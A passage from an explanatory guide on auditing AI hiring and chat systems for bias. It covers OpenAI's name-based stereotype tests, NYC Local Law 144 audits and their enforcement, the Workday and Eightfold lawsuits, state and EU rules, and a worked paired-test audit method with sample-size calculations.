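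Open-ended tasks with long answers produced the most stereotypes, and "Write a story" produced more than any other prompt tested. Some differences were hard to classify as harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists, which some might like and others might not.

A rate of 0.1% is low for any one user, but an assistant that answered ten million such requests a day would produce about 10,000 stereotyped answers. The rate also covers only stereotypes triggered by a name. Many people never give their name, and the study did not vary users' dialect or the other details an assistant might remember about them.

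### Checking the grader

GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender stereotypes and less often on racial ones. When stereotypes are rare, high agreement is weak evidence that a grader can detect them. If one pair in 1,000 contains a stereotype, a grader that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. An auditor should therefore test the grader on a sample with many stereotyped pairs, and record separately how many of them it catches and how many harmless pairs it wrongly flags.

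At these rates, most of a grader's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pairs contain a harmful stereotype, and the grader catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless pairs. It will raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

An auditor can reduce this problem by having the grader judge each pair twice, once on the assumption that the first answer went to a woman and the second to a man, and once the other way round. If false alarms are equally likely under both assumptions, they will roughly cancel when the auditor subtracts one count from the other:

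correct assignment: 90 real + 999 false = 1,089 flags

reversed assignment: 999 false flags

difference: 90

Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 46, so 100,000 pairs are barely enough to detect it. With a million pairs, the difference would be about 900 and the typical chance variation about 145. Few researchers could write a million realistic requests themselves, which is a good reason to use logs.

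Subtraction does not help if the grader has the same bias it is meant to detect. The grader, GPT-4o, found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. ChatGPT may have stereotyped users less by race, or GPT-4o may have been worse at recognising racial stereotypes, and its lower agreement with people on race makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. OpenAI acknowledged that the grader's accuracy and the definition of a harmful stereotype both needed more work. In Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments, models that described African Americans favourably still showed prejudice about their speech. A grader with the same bias could miss condescension in an answer.

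Protecting users' privacy makes mistakes in GPT-4o's grading harder to find. The researchers saw only overall trends from its analysis of private conversations, and human raters judged only public chats. The raters' check on GPT-4o may therefore not apply to the more personal things people ask in private. Outside researchers have even less access. OpenAI published the instructions it gave its models so that others could run similar experiments, but they would have to supply their own requests.

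### Bias tests in system cards

OpenAI now includes a version of the method in its standard evaluations and reports it in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. The test in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 used more than 600 prompts. In each conversation, the user gives a name and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o grades the differences between answers to users with male and female names.

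| Model | Score for harmful differences (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

GPT-5.5's score is 27% higher than GPT-5.4's, but the difference is within the margin of error, so these figures show no clear trend.

The scores are also hard to interpret as rates. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, estimated that they were about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, and divided the results by ten. Taken as a rate, GPT-5.5's score would be about 11 biased answers per 1,000, roughly ten times the overall rate in the 2024 study. The newer model is not necessarily worse, because the prompts are different and dividing by ten is only a rough correction. The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same test.

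Even that comparison is limited, because prompts that exposed stereotypes in GPT-4o-mini may miss those of a model with different training. A new model could therefore score well because its faults are different ones. OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6, again with GPT-4o as the grader. Using the same grader makes results easier to compare over time, but GPT-4o would still miss any kinds of stereotype it missed in 2024.

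The test in these two cards leaves out race, which the 2024 study included. Like that study, it leaves out age and disability. A company that uses one of these models to answer customers has no evidence from this test about how the assistant treats older or disabled people, or about the effect of the company's own prompt.

Other published tests can look like bias tests without measuring unequal treatment. OpenAI scores GPT-5.5 on "hate", which measures whether the model produces hateful content when a prompt invites it. A model could refuse every such request and still write weaker cover letters for women. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a test of GPT-5 for political bias that OpenAI ran with 500 prompts. Political slant can matter to users, but Title VII does not protect political opinion.

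A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers and the organisations deploying their models should therefore concentrate on gathering and disclosing information that people can act on once they know how the model will be used. A bank, for instance, could rerun its customers' questions under different names, using its own prompt and documents. It would learn far more about its assistant this way than from a score on an unrelated task, such as writing fairy tales.

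### What users can report

Users' complaints are a good source of test cases for factual errors because users can often look up a fact. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations that users had flagged as containing false statements, with identifying details removed. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any factual error in the same conversation, and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

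Users can report harm visible in a single answer, such as an insult or an assumption that a wheelchair user must be unemployed. They may also report problems that no auditor thought to test for, because they use the system in situations the auditor has never faced. Unequal treatment is much harder for them to report, and OpenAI expects that individual users are unlikely to notice the differences it measured.

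Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often each group is harmed. Suppose an assistant gives condescending answers to 2% of men and 2% of women, but women report them twice as often. An auditor relying on complaints would see a disparity that does not exist, and could miss a real one if one group rarely complains. People who stop using an assistant after a bad answer are also missing from its later logs.

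### Sampling everyday decisions

An auditor without access to private logs can sample everyday situations instead. Alexander and colleagues based their role-playing experiment with GPT-5.4 on the American Time Use Survey, which sorts what people do all day into 17 broad categories and 465 specific activities. After removing unsuitable entries, they paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 pairings.

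For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options. For example, it turned the activity of providing medical care to children into a choice between giving a feverish child medicine and calling a nurse. The wording was not supposed to hint at the trait being tested, so two researchers tried to guess the trait from the situations, and the team excluded 26 that revealed the trait.

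Once GPT-5.4 had played the 20 characters in each group, the researchers measured the disparity as the gap between the groups that chose an option most and least often:

disparity = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

With six racial groups of 20 characters each, this gap would average about 28 percentage points even if a coin toss decided each character's outcome. Alexander and colleagues therefore compared each gap with the gaps expected by chance if all the groups had the same underlying rate.

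The 506 retained situations covered all 17 categories. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one. In almost half the situations, every member of at least one group made the same choice, although the 20 characters had different backgrounds and personalities.

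Small choices like these can together put a user at a disadvantage. If an agent acted on the assumption in GPT-5.4's role-play that a Native American user prefers informal channels, it might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to rely on in a dispute.

Some of the 506 results could be false positives, because the researchers allowed up to four attempts per pairing and did not correct for the repeated tests. If no real differences existed, about 19% of the 804 pairings, or roughly 149, would still pass at the 5% level within four attempts. That is far fewer than 506, so chance cannot explain most of the results.

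Two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, reproduced the order of the groups in more than 92% of the 306 rerun situations. This only partly confirms the result, because those models played the same characters. If GPT-5.4 had written more reserved personalities for one group, the other models could have reproduced the order by following the descriptions, without any bias of their own. A test with newly written characters, or with identical descriptions and only the group changed, would distinguish bias in the models from the effect of the descriptions.

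### Which disparities people wanted reviewed

Alexander and colleagues next asked 500 US adults which disparities most deserved a review for AI bias. Participants saw two of the 306 situations at a time and picked one, making 8,010 choices in all. The researchers turned these choices into a priority score for each situation with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to build a ranking from pairwise comparisons:

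P(choose i over j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Here βᵢ is the priority of situation i. If βᵢ is 1 point higher than βⱼ, people should pick situation i over situation j about 73% of the time.

When different people judged the same pair, they made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The combined choices still contained some information, because 70 situations ranked clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the choices were randomly shuffled.

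The size of a disparity was only weakly related to the priority people gave it. The correlation was close to zero for race (0.04) and gender identity (0.06). For political ideology it was 0.26, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation in priority. People gave more weight to situations with serious consequences and to those in which a whole group acted alike. An auditor who ranks problems only by the size of the disparity will therefore miss much of what people care about.

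Their priorities did not closely follow the usual areas of regulation either. New York City's audit law covers hiring, and the EU's AI Act singles out uses such as employment and education. The top-ranked situation involved socialising before a job interview, which a hiring audit would not normally cover. High-priority situations appeared in 16 of the 17 categories, and the category explained only 6.4% of the variation. This suggests that people see harm in places where no law requires an audit, but the study did not directly compare regulated uses with unregulated ones, so it does not show that legislators chose the wrong areas.

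Participants' explanations show why their votes should not settle what counts as harmful. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. When male characters called caregivers more often than female ones, a participant rejected the result because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Only a few participants gave reasons like this, so the explanations do not show how common such views are.

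Participants gave situations about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even when every non-binary character made the same choice. Some participants found the portrayal believable. A developer that collects users' judgments should therefore include people from the groups concerned and record minority objections, which an average ranking would hide. The same applies to the human ratings that developers use to check a grader, because a grader can agree perfectly with raters who accept a stereotype and never flag it.

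## Published audits, inspections and lawsuits

Companies own their decision records and conversation logs, so outsiders usually see them only when a company agrees. But a law can require employers to publish test results, and a judge can order a vendor to hand over its data. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, as Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance*. Because employers there have to publish their results, researchers can check how such audits work in practice.

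### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless they meet three conditions:

1. An independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year.
2. The employer has published a summary on its website. It must give the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.
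3. The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor cannot be anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has a financial interest in either, or helped build or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

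The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A company that rejects everyone below a cut-off score without opening their résumés relies on the score alone, so the law covers its screening tool. The law would not cover the same tool if the company's recruiters read every file and gave the score no more weight than experience.

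The rules define a tool's output as a prediction or classification, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A written summary of a résumé does not fit that definition well, so an audit could satisfy the law without anyone checking whether the summaries describe men and women differently.

The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and the auditor doesn't have to check validity, meaning whether the scores predict job performance. An employer could therefore comply with the law while using a tool that rejects most disabled applicants, or one whose scores predict performance no better than chance. An auditor may add other checks, such as a paired test, but the law doesn't require them.

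For tools that produce scores, the audit replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This rate can differ greatly from the share that passes the employer's cut-off. Suppose a screener scores 100 men and 100 women from 1 to 5, and recruiters consider everyone who scores at least 4.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
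| 5 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 or below | 20 | 40 |

The median score is 4, so only applicants with a 5 are above it. The scoring rate is 30% for both sexes, and the published impact ratio is 1.0. But 80% of men and 60% of women pass the real cut-off, a ratio of 0.75. The cut-off can also change which group is favored, as it did when Gaebler and colleagues scored teaching applications with GPT-3.5.

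Local Law 144 does not require a significance test for each ratio. In one of New York City's worked examples, a hypothetical tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. Two more Asian women above the median would have raised the ratio to about 0.56. An employer with these results would have to publish them but could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

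### Employers decide whether the law applies

In late 2023, 155 students helped Wright and colleagues search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have hidden the report on its website, or failed to comply. Because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools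 elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so the law changed what at least one employer did.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A daily fine of $1,500 adds up to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could help the plaintiffs. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that a change to the state's human rights law highlights the risk of using a tool after data have shown a disparate impact. In interviews for a companion study to Wright and colleagues' work, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

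Wright and colleagues examined 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. If employers with poor results tend not to publish, that small number is weak evidence about the tools in use. The researchers knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the published audits contain

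For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Not all such software scores or ranks people, so the gap between the two percentages overstates how many companies should have published an audit.

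In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' sample, only nine of 386 individual ratios (2.3%) were that low, but a single audit contains many ratios. The city's sample audit of a résumé screener has 23. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of audits would include at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants did worse than a group of white applicants. The other 59% had no clear pattern.

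The reports often left out information that a reader would need to interpret these ratios:

| Problem | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

No ratio should exceed 1, because the law requires auditors to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors produced ratios above 1 mainly because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Two reports can therefore give different ratios for the same applicants.

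Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law permits when there are too few records. The city sets no standard for such data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit could reveal anything about how the tool treats people.

The city also lets employers share an audit based on several companies' records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling records can hide a disparity at a single employer, as it did in the pymetrics data. A JetBlue applicant could not tell from the company's report how many of the results came from JetBlue applicants.

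Missing information about race and sex can also change whether a tool seems to pass. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing information belonged to that group:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 200 Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group. The published rate for Black applicants is 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants have no recorded race. If all 50 were Black, the ratio would fall to 0.72 if the tool rejected them all (90/250, or 36%) and rise to 1.12 if it selected them all (140/250, or 56%).

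Among audits that stated how many applicants lacked this information, 70% of the ratios could have been below the four-fifths threshold (0.8) in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since those applicants would rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some companies described these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that biases did not influence its screening, but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

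Changes from year to year are also hard to track. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a matching report for 2024, and some organisations replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The city keeps no public collection, so an outsider who wants to know whether a tool has improved has to save each report before it disappears.

### The state's inspection

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published Audit Report 2024-N-6, which covered the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that its enforcement was ineffective.

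New York State auditors rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A single company could account for several of them. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts such bias audits itself.

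The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when it decided whether these companies had complied. That may explain much of the difference. A reviewer can easily confirm that a web page contains a table of impact ratios, but has to know what to look for and ask the company questions to judge whether the auditor was independent or whether the data came from real applicants.

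The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of companies with published audits. Neither the 1 nor the 17 can be used to estimate how many employers in the city ignore the law, because the lists left out companies that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but complaints rarely reached it. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. In its guidance, the city asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, but an applicant who never received the required notice is unlikely to know either.

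The department had already acknowledged some of these limits. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. She also said that it had received few complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence of compliance when most test calls are misrouted.

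The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, use technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

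Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, and more money and staff, including a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. However, the department could spend its added capacity on those other priorities, so hiring cases may not increase.

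### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 puts its duties, including the audit, on employers rather than on the vendor that built the tool. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether applicants can hold a vendor liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged people because of characteristics including race, age and disability. Workday denies responsibility. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

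The plaintiffs suing Workday argue that employers handed it part of the hiring decision, which makes it their legal agent, someone who acts on another's behalf. Vendors usually argue that only the employer makes that decision. On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed the plaintiffs' claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that such an agent is directly liable for its own part in the screening. The plaintiffs do not have to show first that Workday's customers are liable.

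The judge also found a sufficient link with California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. If that reasoning survives, applicants in other states may be able to use California law against a vendor based in California, even if the vendor's customers are also outside the state.

In her disability claim, Hughes alleges that hiring tools can identify proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a pattern that suggests treatment and recovery, and can screen people out for them. According to HR Dive, the claim concerns asthma and having survived cancer. Audits under Local Law 144 would not detect this kind of discrimination because they do not cover disability. A paired test could check for it by submitting résumés that are identical except for a medical gap in one of them.

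The judge also dismissed Rowe's claim that the tools disadvantaged her as an Asian American, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. She dismissed both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, not because she found the evidence weak.

Her decision to let the remaining claims proceed was not a finding against Workday either. When a company asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The June ruling therefore does not prove that Workday's software is biased.

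Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reports. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still reject the age claims without considering how the software treated older people.

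In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants to bring those claims together. She relied on an allegation that Workday had a unified policy of using its AI recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. More than 15,000 people have since joined the group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break it up. If she agrees, members would have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford to do over one rejected application.

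Workday also opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants covering race, sex, age and disability. A class includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out, whereas people have to opt in to the age group. Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. The hearing on the age group is scheduled for 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

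The central dispute is how much the applicants have in common. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job advertisement; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says two different companies built these features using different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age group.

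Workday's point about configuration is reasonable, because a disparity at one employer does not prove a disparity at another. But if customers' settings differ too much for applicants to sue together, they probably also differ too much for one audit to support a general assurance about the product. The plaintiffs' point is also reasonable, because a model that marks down medical gaps in employment could disadvantage applicants at every employer that uses it.

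Records could settle much of this disagreement by showing which features each employer had turned on, whether the software scored a particular applicant, and how selection rates differed by age for each vacancy. Applicants cannot obtain such records by themselves, and Local Law 144 would not require employers to publish them. The law's basic audit might not even cover Fetch, because the city exempts tools that search a bank of résumés for people who have not applied for the vacancy.

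### Kistler v. Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* is about disclosure, not unequal treatment. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as a dispute over whether an AI tool that scores applicants creates duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law regulates companies that compile reports on people for decisions such as hiring, and gives people the right to see what their reports contain and dispute mistakes.

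The plaintiffs could win without showing that Eightfold's scores disadvantaged any group. A win could help an applicant find a factual error in her file, such as a dismissal that never happened, but the file would not show how the tool had scored other people.

### Legal duties at the end of 2026

US federal agencies have largely reversed their position on disparate impact. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several agencies affirmed that existing discrimination laws apply to automated systems and warned that bias could come from the data, an opaque model, or the way an organisation uses the model. The reversal began with Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 and continued with the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion in June 2026. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools.

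Private plaintiffs can still sue, as Mobley is doing. Federal agencies have retreated only from disparate impact and still recognise disparate treatment, so an employer whose screener gives lower scores to Black names still faces a disparate-treatment claim. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that disparate-impact law remains one of the few ways to hold automated hiring systems to account. She would ask of any screening tool, "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

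State laws now differ considerably:

- **Colorado** has replaced its earlier AI law with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027.
- **Illinois** has, since 1 January 2026, banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, and it requires notice to employees, although the state has postponed the detailed rules (WLF's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)).
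- **Connecticut** has passed SB 5, which requires employers to disclose their use of these tools, but not to audit them, and prevents them from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.
- **California** applies its employment discrimination law to automated screening, and its privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions require compliance from 1 January 2027, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes.

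WLF gives 1 October 2027 as the start date for Connecticut's framework on hiring tools, while Mills gives 1 October 2026 for the rule that AI is no defence. Both could be right if parts of the law start at different times, so an employer should check the act itself. Connecticut also lets courts consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test, but an employer in New York may worry mainly about what a published result will reveal.

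The EU's AI Act classifies AI for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and organisations that use them must keep logs and assign people to oversee the systems. Unlike Local Law 144, the Act does not require employers to publish impact ratios. As adopted in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027, so the Act's current amended text is a more reliable source for the date than older compliance guides.

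## How an organisation audits a workflow, step by step

The law leaves most of the method to the employer. Consider again the company whose screener scores each application from 1 to 5 and passes those that get at least 4. Its audit could go in this order:

1. List every point at which an output affects an applicant.
2. Choose the groups and comparisons, and decide which results will trigger action.
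3. Run paired tests with the real prompts and documents.
4. Compare pass rates for each job.
5. Read a sample of logs and every complaint.
6. Investigate any failure, fix it and test again.
7. Repeat after every change of model or prompt.

A check for factual errors runs alongside, with its own sample and its own owner.

### Listing the outputs and the groups

AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background* maps one such workflow at a recruitment firm. Recruiters find candidates by hand and with an AI tool that ranks people in a database by how well they match the job. They then interview some of the candidates and draw up a shortlist for the client. Bias can enter wherever a person or the tool filters or interprets information.

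For the résumé screener, the list would include the score, the cut-off, the summary, the order in which recruiters see files and any automatic rejection. The job advertisement belongs on it too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced that gendered framing. Each output needs its own test. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model can favour women for the job and still recommend paying them less.

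The company also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender and age in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take them into account. To measure gender bias later, its researchers had to infer gender from first names (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). The method was very accurate for the people it could classify, but it could not classify 5.5% of them, and first names are a much poorer guide to age or disability. A company can avoid the problem by asking for these details on a separate, voluntary form and withholding them from the recruiters and the model.

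### Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

An auditor who looks at the results first can usually find a reason to excuse them. The company should therefore write its rules down before the test. For example:

- **Paired test:** investigate if the 95% confidence interval for the gap excludes zero. Pass the screener only if the interval includes zero and the 90% interval lies within 1 percentage point of zero on either side. Otherwise, collect more pairs, up to a maximum set in advance.
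- **Records:** investigate any job where a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.
- **Factual errors:** investigate if more than 2% of summaries contain a false statement or leave out a required qualification.

The 1-point margin defines how precise a test has to be before the company can call the result reassuring. It does not permit a racial penalty of up to 1 point, because Title VII makes no exception for small penalties. The number of pairs needs a maximum because an auditor who keeps adding pairs and checking for significance will eventually get a false alarm.

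The rules should also name the person who can switch the screener off. Without one, a failed test may lead only to a discussion.

### How many cases the tests need

Auditors usually plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. Approximate sample sizes are:

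pairs needed = 7.85 × D / d²

people needed in each group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

Here d is the gap to detect, D is the share of pairs in which the two decisions disagree, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' selection rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from 80% power.

To detect a gap of 2 percentage points when 6% of pairs disagree, the company needs 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,200 pairs. If it instead compares records of different people and the selection rate is near 50%, it needs 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 9,800 people in each group.

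| Gap to detect | Pairs, if 6% disagree | Pairs, if 20% disagree | People per group, near a 50% selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 15,700 | 39,200 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,900 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 190 | 630 | 1,600 |

Paired tests need fewer cases than audits of past records because both versions of a file have the same qualifications, so differences between applicants add no noise. This advantage shrinks as D, the share of pairs whose two versions get different outcomes, rises. D includes disagreements caused by ordinary variation between runs, and a pilot of about 200 pairs gives a rough value for it. An audit of past records needs fewer people when the selection rate is far from 50%. At a rate near 10%, about 3,500 people per group would be enough to detect a 2-point gap.

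Most employers will never have 9,800 applicants per group for one job, so they can detect only large disparities from their records. Gaebler and colleagues had 801 teaching applications, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the impact ratios were too imprecise for strong conclusions, so the researchers turned to paired tests.

### Running the paired test

Suppose the company takes 1,200 past applications and makes two versions of each, one with a name common among white Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans, with email addresses changed to match. It then runs every file through a copy of the live system, with the full prompt, the documents the software normally retrieves and the usual settings. It also reruns some unchanged files to measure how much the output varies when the input doesn't change. If the screener ranks applicants against each other, the company also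 varies the order in which they appear.

The auditor must submit both versions in the same file format. Webster (2025) cites research by Rhea and colleagues on two commercial tools that predict personality from application materials, which found that the tools' results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the format of the résumé.

The screener passes only the white-named version in 52 pairs and only the Black-named version in 20. The gap is 32 out of 1,200 pairs, or 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1), which is a failure under the company's rules.

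To find the cause, the auditor changes one part of the system at a time and reruns the same pairs. Removing the company description from the prompt makes little difference, but switching off retrieval nearly eliminates the gap. The software had been retrieving notes on successful past hires, almost all of them white. The company then repeats the test for other characteristics by changing, for example, a graduation date or the reason for a career break.

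### Outcomes, logs and complaints

Many vacancies have too few applicants to analyse separately, and pooling vacancies can hide or create disparities. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test avoids this by comparing applicants only with others who applied for the same job, then adding up the differences across jobs.

Suppose a typical vacancy has 10 Black and 40 white applicants, and 20 of the 50 pass. If race made no difference, about 4 of the 10 Black applicants would pass, but only 3 do. In a single vacancy, that gap could easily be chance. Over 30 such vacancies, 90 Black applicants pass when about 120 would be expected. Chance would typically move that total by about 8, so a shortfall of 30 is strong evidence of a disparity. Combining vacancies can still hide gaps that favour different groups in different jobs, so the auditor should also check the larger vacancies individually.

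Logs can help explain such a result. The auditor could read 100 randomly chosen files and another 100 that scored just below the cut-off, where a small penalty is most likely to have changed the outcome. Complaints can also supply test cases. If an applicant says the screener marked her down for a period of medical leave, the auditor can add and remove that leave in a few hundred other files.

Averages in the auditor's report can hide the jobs with the worst disparities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a résumé-screening experiment that had averaged its fairness measures across job descriptions and rankings. A hiring manager would learn more from a statement such as "4 of 60 jobs failed, and at the worst of them women passed half as often as men".

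### The factual-error check

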